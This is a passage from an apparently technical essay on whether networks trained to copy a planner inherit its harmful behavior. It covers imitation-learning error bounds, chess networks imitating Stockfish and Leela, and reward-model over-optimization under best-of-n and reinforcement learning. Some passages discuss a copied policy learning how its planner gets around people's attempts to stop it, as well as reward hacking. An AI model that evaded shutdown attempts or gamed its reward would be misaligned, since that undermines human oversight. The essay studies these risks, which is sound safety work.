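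Nobody could build such a table for most tasks. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe about a million situations, and 300 can describe about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Training has a similar problem. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an essay on when trained systems come to optimize on their own, considers tasks in which every instance needs a completely different policy. The training process then has to divide its effort among all the instances, whereas a system that optimizes at run time can concentrate on the one it is solving.

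A real network avoids this by generalizing from similar cases, with no guarantee that it will do what the planner would have done. So the table shows that a system can do all of a planner's harm without searching, but how much of that harm a trained network can do depends on how well it learned.

### How errors add up over a long task

Researchers in imitation learning have long worried about small errors accumulating. A student that strays from the teacher's path meets situations the teacher never demonstrated, so one mistake makes others more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, warns that a policy with low imitation error can still fail when it runs if the demonstrations do not cover the situations it meets.

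Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the student errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the teacher visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the student's total loss over $H$ steps exceeds the teacher's by at most $H^2\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error of 0.1%, that is 10, out of a maximum possible loss of 100. Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a case in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but must then rely on its own previous output. With the same figures, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per 100 steps, compared with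 the 0.1 that the training error would suggest.

The $H^2$ factor does not weaken the inference from fidelity to harm, because it does not apply to the inheritance bound. One factor of $H$ comes from the chance of leaving the teacher's path at some point, and the other comes from adding up the resulting loss over every later step. The inheritance bound concerns whether a single harmful event happens, so only the chance of leaving the path matters, and that grows no faster than $H\varepsilon$.

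Foster and colleagues showed that even this linear growth is avoidable in some circumstances. They studied behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the student by $\log(1/q)$ when it gave probability $q$ to the action the teacher took. Language models train on the same loss. Their analysis compares two policies by the chance that they disagree *anywhere* in a run, and this chance is the same whether one follows the teacher's path or the student's. For a teacher that never randomizes, their result implies that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

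$$p - Q(E) \le \frac{8 \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

if one treats the harmful event as a reward of 1. Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could have learned. The length of the task does not appear. With a million possible policies and 10,000 recorded runs, the copy's risk is, with 99% confidence, no more than 0.015 below the planner's. In the running example that is a risk of at least 0.285, however many steps a run has. (A neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

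The result assumes that the student could learn the teacher's policy exactly. If the student has to learn a separate rule for each step, $|\Pi|$ grows with the task's length, so the result depends on length again. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, each student had the same architecture as its teacher. Students that learned to control a simulated walking figure or play the Atari game Beamrider fell no further behind their teachers on longer tasks. Students that learned to close brackets in the right order did fall further behind, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy.

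A network that copies a planner may well fail this requirement, because a single pass through the network may not be able to reproduce the result of a deep search. Rohatgi and Block (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no policy available to the student matches the teacher, training that predicts one step at a time can produce an error many times that of the best available policy. This multiple grows at least in proportion to the length of the task. They also prove that the growth is avoidable in principle, if one ignores the amount of computation required.

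Experiments point to the same cause. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), students learned from experts to control simulated walkers, humanoids and dogs in tasks where part of the state is hidden. How far they fell short of the experts depended strongly on the length of the task. Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in similar tasks with well-matched students, so *To Distill or Decide?* suggests that a student's inability to represent the teacher may matter more than a shortage of data. If so, recording more of a planner's runs may not reduce $e$ to zero.

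### Robots and continuous actions

If actions are continuous, as motor torques are, the second premise can fail even when the copy behaves almost exactly like the planner. Suppose the planner always applies a torque of 1.000 and the copy a torque of 1.001. The two never take exactly the same action, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, although a robot arm would hit a bystander about as hard under either policy.

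We can repair the bound by counting only the planner's paths on which small deviations would not prevent the harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the planner follows a path on which the harm would still occur after any deviation of up to a centimeter. If the copy stays within a centimeter of the planner's path with probability at least $1 - e$, its risk of causing the harm is again at least $p - e$.

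But staying that close can be very difficult. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a student's error when it runs can exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even in systems where disturbances die out, and even if the teacher is smooth and deterministic. Their proof uses two physical systems, each with its own teacher, and the student cannot tell from the recorded runs which one it is controlling. Either system would stay stable if the student did nothing, but a student that accurately imitates the recorded actions destabilizes one of them, and small errors then multiply. In a simulation of such a system, applying either no control or random noise led to larger errors at first, but eventually to smaller errors than every learned policy.

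The theorem covers smooth students that act on the current state and either do not randomize or add the same noise everywhere. Robot engineers often use other designs, such as action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a setting in which an ordinary policy's error can grow by a factor of $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while chunks of $k$ actions limit the factor to roughly $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the factor from about a million to about 1,300. A policy that chose every action separately but from older observations did equally well, so the benefit does not come from making fewer decisions.

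Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behavioral cloning also avoids exponential growth in error if the teacher's runs are sufficiently spread out, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends collecting such data deliberately. But if the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded runs can rule out exponential growth.

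A poor copy can still be dangerous. A robot that drifts off course is less likely to complete one of the planner's long, delicate schemes, but it can fall on somebody, which it would not have done under the planner's control.

### Copies that fall between two solutions

A student can also gain or lose a harmful behavior by averaging its planner's actions. Suppose the planner steers a car past an obstacle, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A student trained with squared error averages the two and steers into the obstacle. If the harm is a crash, the planner's risk is 0 and the student's is 1. If the obstacle is a safety barrier and the harm is getting past it, the planner's risk is 1 and the student's is 0.

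The bound still holds in both cases, because the copy never does anything the planner does, so $e$ is 1. A modest squared error does not imply that $e$ is small. A student that outputs a probability for each maneuver can keep both solutions, along with their harm. *Physical AI* treats averaging the solutions separately from the problem of unfamiliar situations, since averaging can occur in situations the student trained on.

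### Rare harms

The bound concerns the situations in which the planner does harm, but developers usually measure a copy's average error over the whole training distribution. When those situations are rare, a low average error is weak evidence about how the copy behaves in them. Suppose dangerous situations come up in one run in a thousand and the planner always does harm in them. One copy follows the planner perfectly in all other runs but never does the harm. A second copy always does the harm and departs from the planner only in harmless runs, at a rate of one run in a thousand overall. Both have a run-level error of 0.001. Over all runs, $p$ is also 0.001, so the bound guarantees only that each copy's risk is at least zero. Telling the copies apart requires testing them in the dangerous situations.

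The data may also contain no example of the harm. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 runs, there is a 61% chance that none of 5,000 recorded runs will include it. Training then gives the copy no direct example of the planner's choice in that situation. The copy might still make the same choice by generalizing from similar situations, but that depends on how the network generalizes and doesn't follow from its fidelity to the data.

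For harms that are rare but not absent, Foster and colleagues use a lemma that can do better than the simple bound. It measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2 = \sum_\tau \left( \sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)} \right)^2,$$

which training with the logarithmic loss keeps small, given enough data and a student able to represent the teacher. Applied to a harmful event, the lemma implies that the copy's risk is at least $(p - D^2)/2$. Suppose $D^2$ is 0.0001, which allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.01. For a harm with a probability of 0.005, the simple bound guarantees nothing, but the lemma guarantees a risk of at least 0.00245. A sufficiently close copy thus has to keep nearly half of even a fairly rare harm.

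Pona asked whether removing unwanted outcomes from a dataset would be as hard as pruning them from a planner's search. It should be easier in one respect, because developers can examine the planner's recorded choices before anyone uses the copy. They would still have to recognize the harmful ones among what may be millions of records, including actions that look innocent until many steps later.

### Obstacles that nobody recorded

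The inheritance argument is weakest for re-planning. When people block the best of a planner's three plans, it switches to the second, which may be just as objectionable. A look-up table does the same only if it has a row for the case in which the first plan is blocked. If nobody blocked that plan while the table was being filled, the row is missing, and the device might keep attempting the first plan or do nothing. The bound doesn't help here, because a new safeguard creates a situation outside the class for which $p$ and $e$ are known. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* wrote that an amortized policy may resemble a direct optimizer in training and "diverge arbitrarily far" from it elsewhere.

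Recording every possible obstacle quickly becomes impractical. Twenty safeguards that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, and a planner might respond differently to each.

Some training methods nevertheless give a copy a lot of experience with things going wrong. The best known is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced to stop errors from compounding. Developers let the copy, or student, act and record what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached. They add these answers to the dataset, retrain the student on all of it, and repeat. In one of the original tests, the teacher was a near-optimal planner for the game Super Mario Bros. A planner is a convenient teacher because developers can query it in as many situations as their computing resources allow.

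DAgger helps more when the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the teacher takes over afterwards, the student's extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now its error in the situations it reaches itself. With $u = 2$, 100 steps and an error of 0.1%, this bound is 0.2, while the quadratic bound is 10. Where recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the advantage disappears. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a proof that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the student can query its teacher.

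A student trained this way learns how the planner recovers from disturbances. If the disturbances include people's attempts to stop the planner, the student also learns how the planner gets around those attempts. The student's training data does not include safeguards that people add later.

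## How closely chess networks copy the search that trained them

The second premise of the inheritance argument is that the copy stays close to its planner. Chess is a good test of this because researchers can run an engine on any position and compare its move with a network's. They can also play the two against each other and count the wins.

### Copying Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to copy Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of a player's chance of winning after a given move. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to produce them.

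They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict these values. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value, without calculating how the opponent might reply.

Chess strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In a tournament among engines and networks, the largest network was rated 2299, and Stockfish, with the time limit used to generate the training data, was rated 2711. By the usual formula, a player rated 412 points lower can expect to score about 9 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point.

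The network came much closer to its teacher on puzzles, which are positions with one clearly winning line of play. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. A solution had to include every move of the line. Only about 1% of the starting positions had appeared in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the result. If the event in the inheritance argument is "finds the winning line", then $p$ is 0.998 and the copy's probability is 0.954, which is only 4.4 percentage points lower.

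One reason for the contrast is that a puzzle takes a few moves, while a game takes dozens and one blunder can lose it. Chess masters who reviewed the network's games for Ruoss and colleagues traced most of its losses against other programs to a single tactical mistake in each game.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the same network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label because online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

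### Agreement move by move

Ruoss and colleagues also measured how often a network picks the move that Stockfish rates highest. A small network of 9 million parameters, trained on a million games, did so 63% of the time. At that rate, it would match Stockfish ten times in a row only about 1% of the time. With an error of $\varepsilon = 0.37$ per move, the bound from the inheritance argument guarantees nothing from the third move on.

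Many of these disagreements are harmless, however, because often several moves were equally good and Ruoss and colleagues arbitrarily picked one as the correct answer. Exact agreement is therefore too strict a test, just as it was for the robot that applied a torque of 1.001 instead of 1.000.

Networks with similar average agreement can also differ widely in the positions that matter most. Ruoss and colleagues trained another network of the same size by behavioral cloning, using only Stockfish's chosen move in each position. Its agreement with Stockfish was 6 points lower than the move-value network's, but its puzzle score was 18 points lower (65.7% compared with 83.3%).

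Part of the reason is that each position provides only one chosen move but about thirty move values. Even when both networks trained on the same number of examples, the cloned one was about 250 rating points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that recording only the best move discards useful information about the alternatives. If so, a student that learns a planner's evaluations may inherit more of its abilities, including harmful ones, than one that learns only its choices.

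Training a network to predict the planner's expected continuation can also help it match the planner's moves. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 10,000 games. A network that learned to predict only Stockfish's next move matched that move 22% of the time. Another also learned to predict the few moves and positions that would follow if both sides played Stockfish's choices, and it matched Stockfish's next move 41% of the time. This second network also used more computation per move, refining its prediction over 20 rounds.

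When the small network was trained on evaluations from Stockfish with ten times as long per move, its puzzle score stayed at about 84%. Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 rating points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy of Stockfish is still out of reach and may require a different kind of network.

### Won games that the copy fails to finish

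The network sometimes fails to win from overwhelmingly strong positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves remaining. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the training data did not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in ten. In a won position, many moves therefore receive nearly the same prediction, and the network chooses among them more or less at random.

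In one game, the small network passed over a mate in three and played a move that led to mate in five. That would also have won if the network had followed through. But it has no record of its earlier choices, so it may switch to a different way of winning on the next move. Each extra move adds another chance to blunder, and the network sometimes draws or even loses. To prevent this in play against people and other programs, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network and Stockfish both estimated that all five had a chance of winning above 99%.

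This failure gives only limited support to the earlier point that a copy is less likely to complete a planner's long schemes than its short ones, because much of the trouble comes from the labels. Training the network to predict the number of moves to checkmate would at least give it a basis for choosing the shorter route.

The network also receives only the current position as input, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and draw the game. The small network also plays worse from positions unlike those it trained on. Its rating fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces move as usual but start in a shuffled order.

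### The same networks with and without search

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles, allow a more direct comparison because each can play with its tree search switched off. The program can then play the move that the network's policy output ranks highest, or it can try each legal move and choose the one with the best result predicted by the value output. Ruoss and colleagues tested both methods alongside a search of 400 rounds per move.

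| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Copy of Stockfish, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |

When its search is turned off, Leela's playing strength drops by 566 points if it plays from its policy and by 440 if it plays from its values. These drops are a kind of amortization gap.

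Networks that play without search have become stronger since those 2024 results. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself, searching about 600 positions per move. The network learned to predict the share of the search's visits that went to each move. If one move receives 420 of 600 visits, a second 120 and a third 60, the network learns to output probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

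Monroe and colleagues tied their ratings to the Stockfish copy's 2299, so the figures are roughly comparable. With a single evaluation per move, their network earned a rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of the puzzles, using about one fifty-sixth of the Stockfish copy's computation. When it compared the values of all legal moves, it earned 2466 and solved 97.2%. Much of the improvement came from a design that fits the geometry of the chessboard, so earlier copies were weak partly because of how they were engineered.

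The new network also became stronger than the network that had guided the search in its training games. Its rating of 2466 is still well below the 2858 that an older version of Leela achieved with a search of only 400 rounds.

### Reading a move from each layer

A copy that is weaker than its planner might err at random, or it might err toward caution, losing the planner's boldest choices first. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found evidence of a lean toward caution in one of Leela's networks, which they studied without its search.

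The network has 15 layers. Each layer adjusts a set of numbers describing the 64 squares, and an output stage turns the final numbers into a probability for every legal move. To find the network's top move partway through, Sandmann and colleagues let it run normally up to a chosen layer and set the contributions of all later layers to zero. They kept the steps that rescale the numbers, because the output stage depends on them, and read off the move probabilities. The method requires no extra training, which could have taught the readout to match the network's final output.

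The moves read from the network's layers were meaningful. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, playing strength rose slowly to a rating of 1082 at layer 10, then quickly to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the favored move was first a queen move, then a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and became the correct knight sacrifice only at the end.

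In other puzzles, the winning move appears in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Among the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had used, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. A sacrifice here means that the player falls behind in material at some point in the winning line.

Sandmann and colleagues also collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. Of these, 87% involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% of the puzzles, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

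Luck probably doesn't explain why some layers find the right move in the forgotten puzzles, even with so many layers. In 63% of these puzzles, the winning move is still ranked first as late as just before the last processing step of the final layer. In 97% of cases, the network's value output also rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move it plays. These puzzles also show the same signs of internal look-ahead that *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported in puzzles the network solves.

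### Steering the network away from safe moves

To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues needed a way to measure it. They used the hand-written scoring rules of an old version of Stockfish, which include terms for the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For a term $c$ and a position $s$, they calculated

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)],$$

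where $\pi(m)$ is the probability the network gives to move $m$ and $s_m$ is the position after that move. Suppose the network gives 70% to a move that improves the safety of its king by 20 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 10. Then $\Delta c$ is $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 10 = 11$.

In the early and middle layers, the favored moves tended to create threats and expose the opponent's king. In the late layers, they shifted toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

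Sandmann and colleagues then worked out which change to the network's internal numbers would most increase its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. During play, they applied the opposite change after layer 13. With this steering, the network solved about 92.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering also recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the settings. Changes in random directions helped much less.

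This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but besides bringing back discarded moves, steering also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The winning move in most of these puzzles is aggressive, so making the network more aggressive should help somewhat, whatever originally caused the error.

### A bold teacher and a cautious student

To test whether the network had simply copied a cautious search, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had produced the training data, with its original settings, on every puzzle in the forgotten set. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the winning move, yet the network typically gave that move a probability of only about 16%.

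The network's caution about sacrifices therefore arose as it learned to copy the search. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions probably never came up in training, so the network had to generalize from others. Giving up material usually loses a game, so avoiding sacrifices is a sensible general rule. A network that uses the same parameters for every position can also apply this rule in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

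The final layer, where most of the winning moves disappear, still adds about 600 rating points to the network's strength. Without it, the network would also miss nearly a quarter of a separate set of puzzles that it now solves.

Leela plays the bold moves again when its search is restored. With a budget of 8 positions per move, it plays the winning move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles. This rises to 92% with 128 positions and 99% with 2,048.

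These puzzles can't show whether the network is too cautious in general. Most puzzles have aggressive solutions, so a network that was too bold as often as it was too cautious would still make mostly cautious mistakes on them. Detecting an overall bias would require a matching set of positions in which the search selects a quiet move and a tempting sacrifice fails. Sandmann and colleagues also tested the cause of the errors in only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

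The copy of Stockfish gives some evidence against a general rule. The masters who reviewed its games called its style aggressive and noted that it often gave up material for long-term advantage. Some of its sacrifices were unsound. In one game, it gave up a piece to expose the opponent's king. Stockfish rated the sacrifice a mistake, and the network won only because the opponent blundered six moves later. In another game, it made a capture that Stockfish rejected, and on the next move its own evaluation changed to match Stockfish's.

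The masters' comments are informal and concern a different network with a different teacher, but they show that a copy can play more boldly than the planner it was trained to imitate. Stockfish's search rules out a sacrifice when it finds the reply that refutes it, but a network that misjudges the resulting position has no search to correct the mistake.

### Training on the results of games

Miłosz and colleagues point out that training a network to imitate a search is not quite the right way to prepare it to play without one. The share of visits the search gives each move is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a weaker player will reach different ones, which is a familiar problem in imitation learning.

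Their remedy was a short period of reinforcement learning. They started from a released Leela network that matches the one Monroe and colleagues tested and had it play against itself without search, using wins, draws and losses as the reward. They also penalized KL divergence from the original network's probabilities, which made the new network less likely to drop moves that the original rated highly. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on mates in four. Playing strength rose by about 12 rating points, or 17 in a variant of the method, with a margin of error of about 8.

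In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice. The additional training corrected 29% of the errors, but none in which the network had ranked the right move sixth or lower or given it a probability below 5%. A network learning by trial and error can only be rewarded for moves it tries, so this kind of training is unlikely to recover a move to which the copy gives almost no probability.

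Miłosz and colleagues suggest that their training may undo the kind of error that Sandmann and colleagues found. That is plausible, but they did not measure whether the corrected moves were bolder than the original ones.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, the highest in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points and it scored only about 22% against the original network. They attribute the weaker play to the narrow selection of training positions, which differ from those in the network's own games. The result also fits the idea that the original network's caution is useful in most positions, since a player trained only on puzzles has learned to look for winning tactics where there usually aren't any.

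### Why a safe chess move is only an analogy

Leela's network supports one part of the case for amortized policies. A copy can lose a planner's rare and surprising choices, even in situations where the planner would make them almost every time. If a planner's harmful actions were rare exceptions to its harmless behavior, a copy might lose some of them in the same way.

But the copy was biased toward what had usually worked in training, which need not be harmless. Suppose a planner runs a chemical plant at full power on most days and cuts the power only when an unusual combination of readings warns of an explosion. A copy with the same kind of bias might miss the warning and continue at full power.

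"Safe" also has a special meaning in chess. A safe move protects the player's king, keeps pieces rather than sacrificing them, and limits what the opponent can do. Outside chess, a system that held on to its resources and guarded against threats to itself would show some of the behavior people fear from power-seeking AI. The network's caution is therefore no evidence that a copied policy would be reluctant to seek power.

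Chess also lacks the flaw that makes extreme solutions dangerous, which is an objective that leaves out something important. Winning is the whole purpose of the game, so a brilliant sacrifice harms nobody, and a network that plays a quiet move instead makes a mistake. The experiments measure how much of a planner's skill the network keeps. Drawing conclusions about harm from them requires assuming that copying would lose harmful choices in the same way as winning ones.

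Even when copying suppresses a choice, the choice may return. Suppose a program's second choice has a probability of 16%. The program will never take it if it always plays its most probable move. But if it chooses at random according to its probabilities, as language models often do, it has an 82% chance of taking that choice at least once in ten independent opportunities. Developers can also bring the choice back unintentionally. A brief round of further training may move it from second place to first, and a search of just eight positions recovered more than half of Leela's missing moves.

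## Overshooting a flawed objective: search at run time compared with training

A chess program optimizes the real goal of the game, but a language model's developers usually have only a rough estimate of what people want. They can optimize that estimate by search or by training, which allows a direct comparison of how the two methods behave when the objective is flawed.

The estimate usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give higher scores to the kind they picked. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model produces $n$ answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is direct optimization, because the search starts again with every question, and it takes about $n$ times as much compute as producing a single answer. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model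 until it tends to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortization with an objective loss.

Either method can over-optimize, meaning the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Suppose a model's ordinary answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and the reward model ranks them correctly, but one answer in a thousand is worthless text that gets the highest score. Best-of-$n$ picks the worthless text whenever it is among the samples. The average quality is 50 with one sample, peaks at 94 with about 31 samples, and then falls to 92 with 64 and 37 with 1,000. Reinforcement learning on the same scores, if it found the worthless text and nothing held it back, would eventually produce that text every time.

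### How far best-of-n moves a model

Researchers often measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-$n$ they can calculate it without running anything. Rank all possible answers by score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given one. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact distribution that best-of-$n$ produces. If the model is very unlikely to give the same answer twice, best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-$n$ selects. For those answers $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

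$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $n = 64$, this is $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2 nats. Reaching twice that many nats takes about 1,550 samples, and reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion. The number of samples needed therefore limits how far best-of-$n$ can move from the policy it samples from. Best-of-$n$ also can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before, so best-of-64 can raise the worthless text in the example from 0.1% to at most 6.4%. Reinforcement learning has neither limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

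### The 2022 measurements

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judgment with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

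The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these two curves to the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}} d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce the gain later. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has lost its entire gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its entire gain only at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

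Best-of-$n$ both improves and overshoots at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further for the same benefit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had similarly reported that, at the same average reward, people found the two methods' summaries about equally good, although the trained policy was further from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting the reward.

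If the methods are instead compared at equal proxy scores, their curves look much alike, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reaches a higher gold score at its peak. These results don't support a general claim that a trained policy overshoots either more or less than a search.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises on average half as fast as the proxy score. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points better on the gold model, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points better. Because the average gold score never falls in this case, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy learned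 from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Larger proxies and more data improved the results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

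### Newer measurements

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found the same rise and fall with real people as judges, for both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. Overshooting depended heavily on how consistent the labels were. Neither method overshot in the range they tested when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the preferences, but both did when the preferences came from 13 simulated annotators and a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) puts the turning point for best-of-$n$ under that much noise at only 16 samples.

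*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the true reward under best-of-$n$ changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, which would make the best $n$ easy to find. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the average quality of answers at rank $u$ under the proxy is $u - 1.776u^2 + 0.924u^3$, which rises, falls slightly and rises again. The average quality of the selected answer is 0.139 for $n = 1$, 0.148 for $n = 2$, 0.140 for $n = 10$ and 0.146 for $n = 100$, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, as in the example of the worthless text.

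In the largest recent replication, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and as many as 8,192 samples per question. They wanted to know how the achievable gain depends on $M$, the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. In their theoretical model it grows roughly as

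$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization has no more information to draw on. The formula is discouraging about data as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The measured peaks fit this pattern closely, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fit almost as well.

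Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-$n$ with an idealized version of reinforcement learning. They gave more weight to sampled answers with higher proxy scores. This approximates the policy that training with a KL penalty would ideally reach, but they didn't train one. So search and the ideal result of training appear to have the same weakness, though real training may add errors of its own.

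One such difference is that best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-$n$, yet can give worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer do better than simpler ones on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a policy against them. The survey also reports that methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way at high KL divergence.

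A trained policy can also go beyond what a practical search would find. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared an image generator before and after reinforcement learning, using prompts that asked for particular objects, colors and positions. When prompts specified positions, such as one object to the left of another, eight pictures from the original model included a correct one for only 52% of the prompts, while a single picture from the trained model was correct for 92%. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original failed in 128 attempts. The original solved half of those when given 1,024 attempts.

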